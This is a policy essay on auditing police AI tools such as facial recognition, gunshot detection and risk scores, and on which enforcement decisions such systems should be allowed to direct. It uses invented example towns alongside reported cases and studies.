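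If the system flags a face without alerting officers, nobody asks the man his name to check the match. The auditors would have to compare the pictures themselves, which is the task they don't trust the software to do, or rely on the volunteers. A man wanted for murder might also walk past without officers being alerted. Ashby could let one supervisor see the alerts and release those that concern a serious danger, as long as the auditors get a record of each exception.

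### How many alerts make a fair test?

If the trial produces 50 alerts and all of them are correct, the system may still make mistakes. A system that is wrong 5% of the time would get 50 in a row right about 8% of the time.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct alerts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for small error rates. Fifty correct alerts in a row therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 6%. To show that it is below 1%, Ashby needs about 300 correct alerts in a row, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

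A single mistake raises the number considerably.

| Errors found | Alerts needed to show an error rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300 |
| 1 | about 470 |
| 2 | about 630 |
| 3 | about 770 |

The test can also fail good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 alerts without a mistake. Ashby should therefore plan for a longer trial and fix its length in advance, because if the police can stop whenever the figures look good, they will sometimes pass a bad system.

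When there are errors, the range of plausible error rates is wide. The first three months of the Western Australian trial had eight errors in 209 alerts. That result would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere from roughly 2% to 7%.

Results for smaller groups are even less certain. If 30 of Ashby's alerts concern Black women and two are wrong, the error rate is 6.7%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 22%. If none of the 30 is wrong, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Ashby may wait years for enough street alerts to compare groups, so it should recruit volunteers from each group instead. It would need about 200 volunteers per group to have an 80% chance of noticing that the system finds 90% of wanted people in one group and 80% in another.

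All these figures assume that the errors are independent. If a commuter who resembles a wanted man sets off a false alert every workday for a month, the auditors have about twenty errors but evidence about only one face. They should report both the number of false alerts and the number of people affected.

### From the scan to the verdict

Once officers start receiving alerts, each alert needs a record that someone can trace through to its outcome. The record should contain the images or data behind the alert, the score, the threshold, and the versions of the software and watchlist. It should also show which officer reviewed the alert, for how many seconds, and what they decided and why. If there was an arrest, the record should list the other evidence the officer had beforehand and, later, the charge and the result in court. A single number should identify the case throughout, and the system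 should enter it automatically because officers in Chicago often failed to enter it themselves.

With these records, auditors can count how many people remain at each stage. A system might produce 1,000 alerts, 400 stops, 100 arrests, 60 charges and 20 convictions. If the police publish only the 100 arrests, nobody can see the 300 people officers stopped and let go, or the 40 they arrested but never charged.

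The auditors also need to know whether officers' overrides were right, because the override rate doesn't show whether officers can tell a good alert from a bad one. Suppose Ashby and Corran each receive 100 alerts, ten of them wrong, and officers in each town override ten. In Ashby, nine of the overridden alerts were wrong, so officers act against one innocent person and let one wanted person go. In Corran, only one was wrong, so they act against nine innocent people and let nine wanted people go.

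To measure this before anyone gets hurt, auditors could slip false alerts into an exercise. Officer Hale would get an alert for a volunteer who only looks like the person on the watchlist, and the auditors would see whether she noticed. They could test detectives with old case files that put the wrong candidate at the top of the list. Officers probably do better in an exercise than on duty, because they know that someone may be watching. But if Hale misses half the false alerts even then, Ashby can't count on her to catch them on a busy Saturday.

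A test result is valid only for the version of the system that was tested. If Ashby lowers the match threshold, doubles the watchlist or installs an update, the old error rate no longer applies. The log should record each change, who made it and who approved it, and the auditors should repeat the relevant tests. A public log like this would have shown in June 2017 that ICE's software could no longer recommend releasing anyone.

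### What an accuracy test can miss

A list of false alerts leaves out the people the system should have flagged but didn't, who were the main concern with both VioGén and Oxrec. These misses are harder to count because there is no alert to investigate. Auditors have to look for them by putting volunteers on the watchlist and sending them past the camera, or by reviewing a random sample of cases the system scored as low risk. A review can still overlook some misses because, as in the Manchester research, a woman who made no further report may have been too frightened to call.

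An arrest can also make a wrong alert look correct. In one of the Chicago cases, an alert for a single gunshot sent officers to a building, where they stopped a man who came out from the side of it. They found an open can of alcohol and a crack pipe in his pockets and arrested him for drugs. The alert may have been right, but the drug arrest isn't evidence that there was a gunshot. If the police count every arrest as a success, a system that sends officers to enough people will always seem to work, because some of them will be carrying something illegal. Auditors should count an alert as correct only if independent evidence confirms what the alert reported.

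Choudhury's case is another version of the same problem, because the photograph that led to his second wrongful arrest came from his first. After laboratory tests showed that the police's software made more mistakes with Black and Asian faces, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said there was "no evidence of adverse impact in any individual case" and attributed this to luck. Choudhury's arrest then became public. A statement like the association's means very little unless someone counts the arrests that follow a wrong match.

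The third gap is that police reports can conceal the role software played. Resch's *Digital Parallel Construction* warns defence lawyers about reports that start their account after software has supplied the suspect's name, as the complaint against Alain Vizcay Osorio did. In one of his examples, a detective runs a blurred number plate through an AI enhancement tool, which may invent characters, and then writes that an officer "observed" the plate. In a Washington State case, the judge excluded an enhanced video offered by the defendant after finding that the software had added about sixteen times as many pixels as the original contained and created false detail.

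Auditors can measure how often police conceal their use of the software from judges. They could take 100 searches that preceded an arrest from the software's log and read the warrant application in each case. If 40 applications don't mention the software, judges lacked important information in 40% of the sampled cases. This works only if officers can't delete entries, so the system should send auditors a copy of each log entry as soon as it is recorded.

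### Telling defendants and other people

If a woman is in jail because of one wrong match, her lawyer needs the records of her own case, because an audit of averages won't help her. Resch recommends asking for the complete list of candidates with their scores, the picture the police searched with and any changes they made to it, the threshold, the time of each search, and the names of the people who reviewed the results. The complete list matters because it could show that she was one of eight candidates with similar scores, which would greatly weaken the claim that the software identified her.

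The police can only hand over records they have kept. In September 2024 prosecutors in King County, Washington, told local police forces that they would not accept report narratives written with AI. One of their reasons was that Draft One, a program that writes reports from body camera audio, didn't keep its draft, so nobody could later tell which words were the program's and which were the officer's. A police force should not buy a system that discards such records.

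The prosecution should hand over the records as soon as it relies on the arrest to hold someone, even if the defense lawyer doesn't know software was involved. Kimberlee Williams, for example, would have needed them in her first week in jail.

Officers should also tell people they stop and release that an alert led to the stop. Hale could give the man at the bus station a slip that mentions the facial recognition alert and gives a reference number and the address of an independent complaints body. Warning a fugitive that he is on a watchlist makes no sense, but police should tell people who are on risk lists, because they can stay on them for years without being wanted for anything. Half of the Los Angeles areas that the auditors visited wrote to the people on their lists, and the department planned to let people appeal under a revised version of the programme. If telling someone would damage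 an investigation, a judge could allow a delay and set a date for reviewing it.

### Who should audit, and who can switch the system off?

Operation LASER in Los Angeles shows why auditors should be independent. The city's first evidence for the programme came from Justice & Security Strategies, a company that had helped design it and received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in federal grants spent on it. The company credited the programme with cutting homicides in one area by 56% in a year, from 36 to 16. The inspector general knew of no other studies. His office later found that violent crime fell by 5% inside the programme's zones and by 4% outside them from 2017 to 2018. The two sets of figures cover different years and crimes, so they don't show that the company was wrong, but the city had relied for years on an evaluator with an obvious interest in finding that the programme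 worked.

Neither the police force nor the supplier should choose the auditors, pay them directly or approve what they publish. A national audit office, an inspector general or a regulator could do the work and hire specialists for the technical tests. The auditors need the raw logs, the watchlist, a working copy of each software version and the right to interview officers. Much of this belongs to the supplier, so the force has to secure the auditors' access in the contract. The Netherlands Court of Audit made a similar recommendation after finding that two organisations had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

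Auditors also need some power over the system. Britain's government has created a body called Police.AI to scrutinise these tools, but Cardoso argues it will achieve little unless it can regulate them. The Chicago findings came out after the city had renewed the contract, while the Los Angeles commissioners could question the police chief in public, and the programme ended the day after they did.

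One workable arrangement would let the auditor suspend a system's alerts for a month without anyone's permission. The grounds should be few and clear, such as missing logs, an unreported change, or an error rate above the agreed limit. A court or elected council would then decide whether to restart the alerts. The police chief should also be able to suspend them, but not to overrule the auditor.

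Suspending a system can also do harm. The Dutch auditors found that when a benefits agency stopped using one of its algorithms, staff had more manual work and got fewer warnings of possible misuse. If Spain switched off VioGén overnight with nothing to replace it, some women might lose protection. Switching off the camera at Ashby's bus station would be much safer, because officers could go back to their earlier ways of looking for wanted people. The first audit should include the plan for what officers will do during a suspension.

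### Cost, secrecy and security

Police forces can reasonably object that these audits are expensive, especially for a small town. Collecting 300 alerts would take around five months at the rate of the Western Australian trial, which was about 15 a week. Forces that use the same software could share the cost of laboratory tests, and each would then have to check only its own cameras, watchlist and officers. Chicago was paying about $11 million a year for ShotSpotter, so 1% of that would have paid for a $110,000 audit every year. A town with too few alerts for a proper test can't know its error rate and should treat each alert as an untested tip.

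Most of these tests, like the National Physical Laboratory's searches for people whose identities it knew, don't require anyone to read the code. This limits the risk that an audit will expose trade secrets, which is the objection suppliers raise. If an auditor needs the code, perhaps to find out why a score changed, a confidentiality agreement can protect the supplier. A contract that stops the police from telling a court what software they used is much harder to justify, and a force shouldn't sign one.

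The objection from operational security is stronger. If the Border Patrol published the exact travel patterns that trigger a stop, smugglers would change their routes. The police should therefore show the criteria to the auditors and a judge but not publish them. But smugglers learn nothing useful from how many drivers officers stopped last year, how many had done nothing wrong, how the errors were distributed across groups, or whether the system uses bank records. The police can publish that information, along with the auditors' findings and a list of changes to the system that leaves out the sensitive details. When a defendant's case depends on a secret rule, the judge can let the defence lawyer see it under an order not to pass it on.

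## Which enforcement decisions, if any, should a machine be allowed to direct?

The town of Ashby can use an audit to learn how often its camera system makes mistakes, but it still has to decide what officers should have to do when they get an alert. There are five main proposals. A government could ban the system, or the surveillance that feeds it. It could let the system advise and have a named officer decide. It could also require officers to find corroboration before they act. It could give the system more authority over mild, reversible actions than over coercive ones. Or it could let the system direct officers wherever it outperforms them.

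Four cases show how enforcement decisions differ. Ashby's cameras match a man at the bus station to someone with a valid arrest warrant. Microphones pick up what may be gunshots behind a supermarket. Number-plate records show that a driver has made three short trips to a border town in a month. A risk score ranks a man among the ten people in Ashby most likely to commit serious violence this year.

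| Proposal | Valid warrant | Possible gunshots | Travel pattern | Predicted violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Officers find him another way | Police wait for a call | No stop | No arrest |
| A named officer decides | Officer may arrest | Controller may send a car | Officer may stop the driver on lawful grounds | Officer still needs evidence of an offence |
| Mandatory corroboration | Arrest after confirming his identity | Send a car, but detain people only on other evidence | Stop only with other evidence of smuggling | No arrest without evidence of an offence |
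| Graded authority | System may direct an identity check, not the arrest | System may send a car | System may only advise | System may suggest help, not an arrest |
| Direction if the system beats officers | System orders the arrest | System sends the car | System orders the stop | System orders the arrest |

### Banning the system or its data

A ban protects people best against abuse. The mayor of Brill couldn't pick out strike leaders by their phone calls if the town had no phone records to search. But a ban also has the greatest drawbacks. The wanted man would catch his bus, and if nobody phoned the police about the gunshots, a wounded person would wait longer for help.

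Critics of these systems often ask for something narrower. In *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch objects that facial recognition has spread without specific legislation and argues for a legal framework. The EU bans only some uses, including crime predictions based solely on profiling.

An American task force of police executives, civil rights advocates, technologists and formerly incarcerated people produced the Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026). It tells agencies to reject any system that tracks people for constitutionally protected activities, unless they can remove the problem. The mayor's rule about union calls would fail that test. It also tells them to reject systems that make autonomous decisions about liberty "without the possibility of substantial human review". Brill's standing order would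 fail that test too, but Corran could argue that its officers can review the decisions, even if they hardly ever do.

Police can get around a ban that names a technology. The Council on Criminal Justice points out that staff already use general-purpose chatbots for case work without any purchase that would trigger a review. A ban on buying predictive policing software wouldn't stop an analyst from pasting a man's record into a chatbot and asking how dangerous he is. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) therefore wants rules that cover any tool used to identify, monitor or profile people for law enforcement. It would apply them to tax and benefits authorities as well as the police.

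A silent trial could justify loosening a ban on face matching if it showed that many wanted people walk past the cameras and that officers would not otherwise find them. Logs showing that officials had searched for protesters would justify tightening the rules again. However accurate risk scores became, a high score would not justify arresting someone who hasn't done anything.

### A named officer decides

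Police leaders favour leaving the decision to a human. Alex Murray, the AI lead for Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, promises in *Policing will always use Artificial Intelligence responsibly* (2024) that a trained human officer will always make the final decisions. Rowley, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, agrees in *The Commissioner's full speech on the Met's use of technology* that AI should "support, not make decisions". The president of the International Association of Chiefs of Police writes in Police Chief Magazine's *President’s Message* that AI should support officers, not replace them. Liberty, which is often at odds with the police, also wants a human to decide.

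They disagree about how to hold the police to this. All members of the chiefs' council endorsed the NPCC's *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023), which commits forces to give "due regard" to its principles. Cardoso says Liberty is still waiting for them to keep that promise. Rowley argues that police will fail if they must wait for new legislation for each new capability, and that existing laws and at least five regulators and commissioners already constrain them. He has some support from the High Court, which dismissed a challenge to his force's facial recognition policy in April 2026.

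Cardoso accepts that Parliament can't pass a law for every new tool. She wants one adaptable law, a regulator with real power, and public money only for forces that can show a tool is effective, safe and compatible with people's rights. Her position is closer to Rowley's than it first appears. The sharper dispute is over timing. In the same speech, Rowley announced a wider rollout of facial recognition cameras on street infrastructure in central London, and Liberty (2026) asked why the force was expanding before strong legislation existed.

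Naming the officer makes it harder for a force to blame the software, but Officer Hale didn't choose the software or the threshold. The College of Policing's *Appendix 2* (2025) makes the chief constable responsible and accountable for these tools, including their effectiveness and safety. An arrest record should therefore name both the officer and the chief constable.

Corran already has a named officer for every arrest, so it can easily follow the rule on paper while the system directs officers in practice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a general framework for AI agents, warns that even an agent that only advises can indirectly degrade human decisions. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, describes one way this could happen. According to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, he warned that an officer may check the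 first few AI-written reports line by line, but stop reading closely after dozens that seem accurate. The same could easily happen with alerts, though he was warning about reports and not measuring how officers treat alerts.

A police force needs to know how often its officers catch false alerts planted by auditors. If they catch nearly all of them, it may be enough for the system to advise and a named officer to decide, but if they miss half, the force also needs a rule about what evidence an arrest requires.

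### Take the match out of the file

*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes such a rule in the form of a question: without the algorithm's suggested name in the case file, what reliable, independently obtained evidence would still connect this person to the offence? The article takes Detroit's settlement as its model. The settlement bars arrests based on a match and a line-up built from it, and requires detectives to document independent evidence and have a supervisor review it.

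It is better to apply the test by asking whether the evidence would probably look the same if the software had picked an innocent lookalike. Detectives usually look for evidence about a person only after somebody suggests a name, so if the test excluded everything they found because of the match, no match could ever lead to an arrest.

When software suggests a suspect from a photograph, a detective needs a phone record more than another opinion about the photograph. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the software suggests 100 people in different cases, of whom 10 are thieves and 90 are lookalikes. Witnesses at line-ups pick 8 of the thieves, but they also pick 54 of the lookalikes, who were included because they resembled the thieves. Someone picked by a witness is therefore only 13% likely to be a thief. If phone records place 9 of the thieves and 1 of the lookalikes near the crimes,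 someone whose phone was there is 90% likely to be a thief.

Without the alert, there is still a warrant for the man at the bus station, so Hale only has to confirm his identity. Without the gunshot alert, police may at first have no evidence of a shooting, so the test should apply to detaining people at the supermarket, not to sending a car there. The officer may still have a reason to stop the driver, such as an air freshener that blocks the view, so the rule should count only evidence of smuggling, the offence that actually prompted the stop. For the man with the high risk score, there is no alibi or fingerprint evidence to check because the predicted crime hasn't happened. Police could arrest him only for something he had already done, such as making a threat.

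Officers could also satisfy the rule by making weak evidence look strong. Cardoso reports that several rape convictions are under review because a Derbyshire detective gave a chatbot biased prompts when preparing evidence. The detective allegedly asked for briefings that would ensure prosecutors authorised charges. A supervisor who reads only such a briefing might find it convincing, so supervisors need to see the original records.

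The rule leaves some guilty people free while detectives look for evidence. A force can estimate the resulting harm by recording how many suspects it later proved guilty, how long the rule delayed their arrests, and what they did in the meantime. If delays often led to serious harm, the force might let officers question someone on a match alone. If wrongful arrests continued, it should check which kinds of evidence had satisfied the rule in those cases and stop accepting them.

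### Sending help and using force

The gunshot case is different because a machine can direct officers' attention without directing them to use force. Sampson, the former UK commissioner, contrasts "ordering provisions off the shelf and ordering people off the street". Computers already help allocate officers to incidents, and he doesn't regard that as exercising discretionary power over anyone.

Sending a police car to what turns out to be a firework wastes twenty minutes of police time, but if the machine orders officers to handcuff whoever is behind the supermarket, its mistake puts an innocent person in handcuffs.

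Drones make the separation clearer. Rowley says his force's drones attend around 200 incidents a week and arrive in about two minutes, while response officers take nine on average. A system that sent a drone to the supermarket could show officers a burst tyre before anyone arrived with a weapon. The drone would also film everyone nearby, so the force needs limits on what footage it keeps.

Police attention can itself do harm. An officer told of gunshots may mistake a phone for a pistol, as the Baltimore officers were primed to do with a crisp packet. Chicago officers also cited the number of alerts in an area as a reason to suspect the people there. A force that lets software send cars should label each alert as unconfirmed and forbid officers from using it as grounds to search anyone. If stops near false alerts still increase, the software should then need a controller's approval to send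 armed officers.

The same distinction applies to predicted violence, because the man at the top of Ashby's list could refuse a social worker's offer of help but not a police raid.

### More force, less authority

Graded authority builds on this distinction. Several British proposals would make the level of approval depend on how a system is used. In its response to the government's consultation, Liberty asks for a model inspired by the EU AI Act, in which the most intrusive uses need the highest justification and independent authorisation. The legal scholar Gikay (2026) would keep forces' internal approval for facial recognition but add independent approval for deployments that need closer scrutiny. The Home Office asks in its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* whether some uses need higher authorisation. These proposals don't directly settle how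 much the machine may decide once somebody has approved its use.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. They define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Officers in Corran are called approvers but act more like observers.

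*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, limits a system's autonomy using four ratings: how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the system has done at that task. When errors have serious legal or safety consequences, even a system with the best possible ratings for everything else gets only Tier 2 autonomy; the highest is Tier 4. If the output is hard to verify, the task is "AI-restricted".

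The framework doesn't discuss policing, but it gives sensible results for the test cases. Hale can check the wanted man's identity in minutes. If the man on the risk list is jailed, nobody can check whether he would have attacked someone. Police would also struggle to verify whether the driver is smuggling without a search, which is the intrusion they would need to justify.

The Council on Criminal Justice's scheme separates the cases less well. It puts any system that influences a stop, search or arrest in its "substantial risk" category, so all four would probably land there. The Council advises agencies to generally avoid such a system unless good evidence shows a benefit. By that standard, a police force would need to see published results from the Border Patrol's travel flags before adopting anything similar.

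Grading takes time and paperwork, and officers can exploit the gaps between grades. For example, a machine may be allowed to direct only a conversation, but the officer then asks to search the car, the driver refuses, and an hour later they are both waiting for a drug dog. Each increase in coercion should therefore require new grounds that don't come from the machine. Police forces may also rate their own systems as low risk. The Council on Criminal Justice tries to counter this by suggesting that "substantial" could start at 4 on a scale of 1 to 10.

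*HAIF* has a useful rule for loosening the limits. A system can improve its performance rating only through evidence from lower tiers. Good results from advising controllers about gunshots might earn a system the authority to send cars, but they would not be evidence of whether it should order arrests. The system should move back down after a serious error or a software update that makes the old results out of date.

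### Where thirty stakeholders drew the line

In a study published in August 2026, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether people with different interests could agree on such limits. Fifteen police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics spent a day in small mixed groups. Groups could rate each use of AI as low risk, medium risk (deployment only in specific contexts with rigorous checks), or unacceptable risk. Not every group discussed every use.

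| Use of AI | Low | Medium | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Predicting who will be a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Transcribing or translating calls and interviews | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Jorgensen and colleagues write that participants rejected three uses outright, meaning that the average rating was above medium. The groups were unanimous only in rejecting the prediction of reoffending, and split over predicting victims and over whether software should advise on dropping an investigation. Each group included both police and community representatives, so the split doesn't show that police disagreed with the public.

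Participants accepted live facial recognition only for serious crimes, with checks on who was on the watchlist and where the cameras went. That standard would cover the man with a warrant if he is wanted for robbery, but not for possessing cannabis. They accepted hotspot maps for planning but didn't think more arrests were a worthy goal in themselves. On reoffending, they suggested asking what would help a person avoid it, such as housing or work.

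The groups generally rated a tool as riskier if it seemed likely to replace an officer's judgement rather than inform it. This gives some support for letting machines advise officers but not direct them, although none of the 13 uses they rated involved a machine ordering an arrest. Jorgensen and colleagues warn police and suppliers not to cite the study as an endorsement. The groups didn't include people who refuse to work with the police at all, and most British officers don't carry guns, so a mistaken stop may be more dangerous elsewhere.

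### If the machine is simply better

It is hard to find anyone who openly defends letting an AI system direct force wherever it performs better than officers. Sampson comes closest, but he takes no position and only asks whether police who have spent public money on such a system aren't "duty bound to maximise its efficacy". He also asks people who would give it no discretion to consider whether its decisions could prevent the sexual exploitation of children when nothing else could.

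That is a serious argument, since every wrong override can leave a victim unprotected. But buying a system doesn't create a duty to use it for everything it can do. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) says that AI must demonstrably outperform the alternatives, or match them at lower cost, and that no benefit can justify giving up due process. Under these principles, outperforming officers would not be enough to justify letting a system give orders.

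A police force could try to pass the performance test by choosing an easy comparison. Rowley says that a facial recognition alert is nearly three times as likely to lead to an arrest as a conventional stop and search. But the cameras look for people the police already want, while an officer who searches a stranger is trying to find out whether there is any reason to arrest them. The figure therefore doesn't support letting alerts direct arrests, and Rowley doesn't conclude that it does.

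Software can also outperform officers and still be wrong about most of the people it selects. Suppose that officers find contraband in 2% of the cars they stop for suspicious journeys, and in 4% of the cars that software selects. The software's hit rate is twice as high, but 96 of every 100 drivers it selects have nothing illegal. The rule would need to set a minimum hit rate as well as require the software to beat officers. The comparison doesn't apply to predicted violence, because officers have no power to arrest people for crimes they might commit next year, and predicting those crimes more accurately wouldn't give a machine that power.

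A trial comparing binding orders from the system with optional advice could justify letting it direct more decisions, but it would be wrong to run such a trial on arrests before the system had passed a long trial on milder enforcement actions.

### Would more capable systems change the answer?

More accurate systems would weaken the objections about false alerts, but they could also make the human check less useful. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10 people in a month. Officers expect mistakes and catch 8 of them, so 2 innocent people are detained. An update cuts the false alerts to 3, but officers now trust the system and catch none, so 3 innocent people are detained. If another update cuts the false alerts to 1 and officers still catch none, 1 innocent person is detained, which is fewer than when officers were catching most of the mistakes.

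At that point, accuracy gives little reason to keep an officer who only repeats the system's comparison, and the case for letting the system direct the decision is strongest. The remaining reasons to keep a person, such as mercy, the chance to question the grounds, and the ability to refuse an abusive order, never depended on accuracy.

A more capable system would weaken some of these too. It might explain its reasons clearly enough for Hale to check them, or notice that the man on bail was on his way to a hospital. The danger of abuse would probably grow, because the owner of a system that finds people reliably can change what it looks for and use it to find strike leaders. Greater capability may also do little to improve predictions of violence. Jorgensen and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem, not the technology, limits the accuracy of tools for predicting domestic violence.

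So there would be a good case for letting a very accurate system send a car to the gunshots, and perhaps for letting it direct Hale to check the wanted man's identity. The case for letting it order the driver's stop would still be weak, and there would be no case for letting it order the arrest of the man on the risk list. The system could also be allowed to block an arrest. If the court's register showed that a judge had withdrawn the warrant last week, the system could stop Hale from arresting the man at the bus station. If the register was wrong, officers could usually arrest him later.
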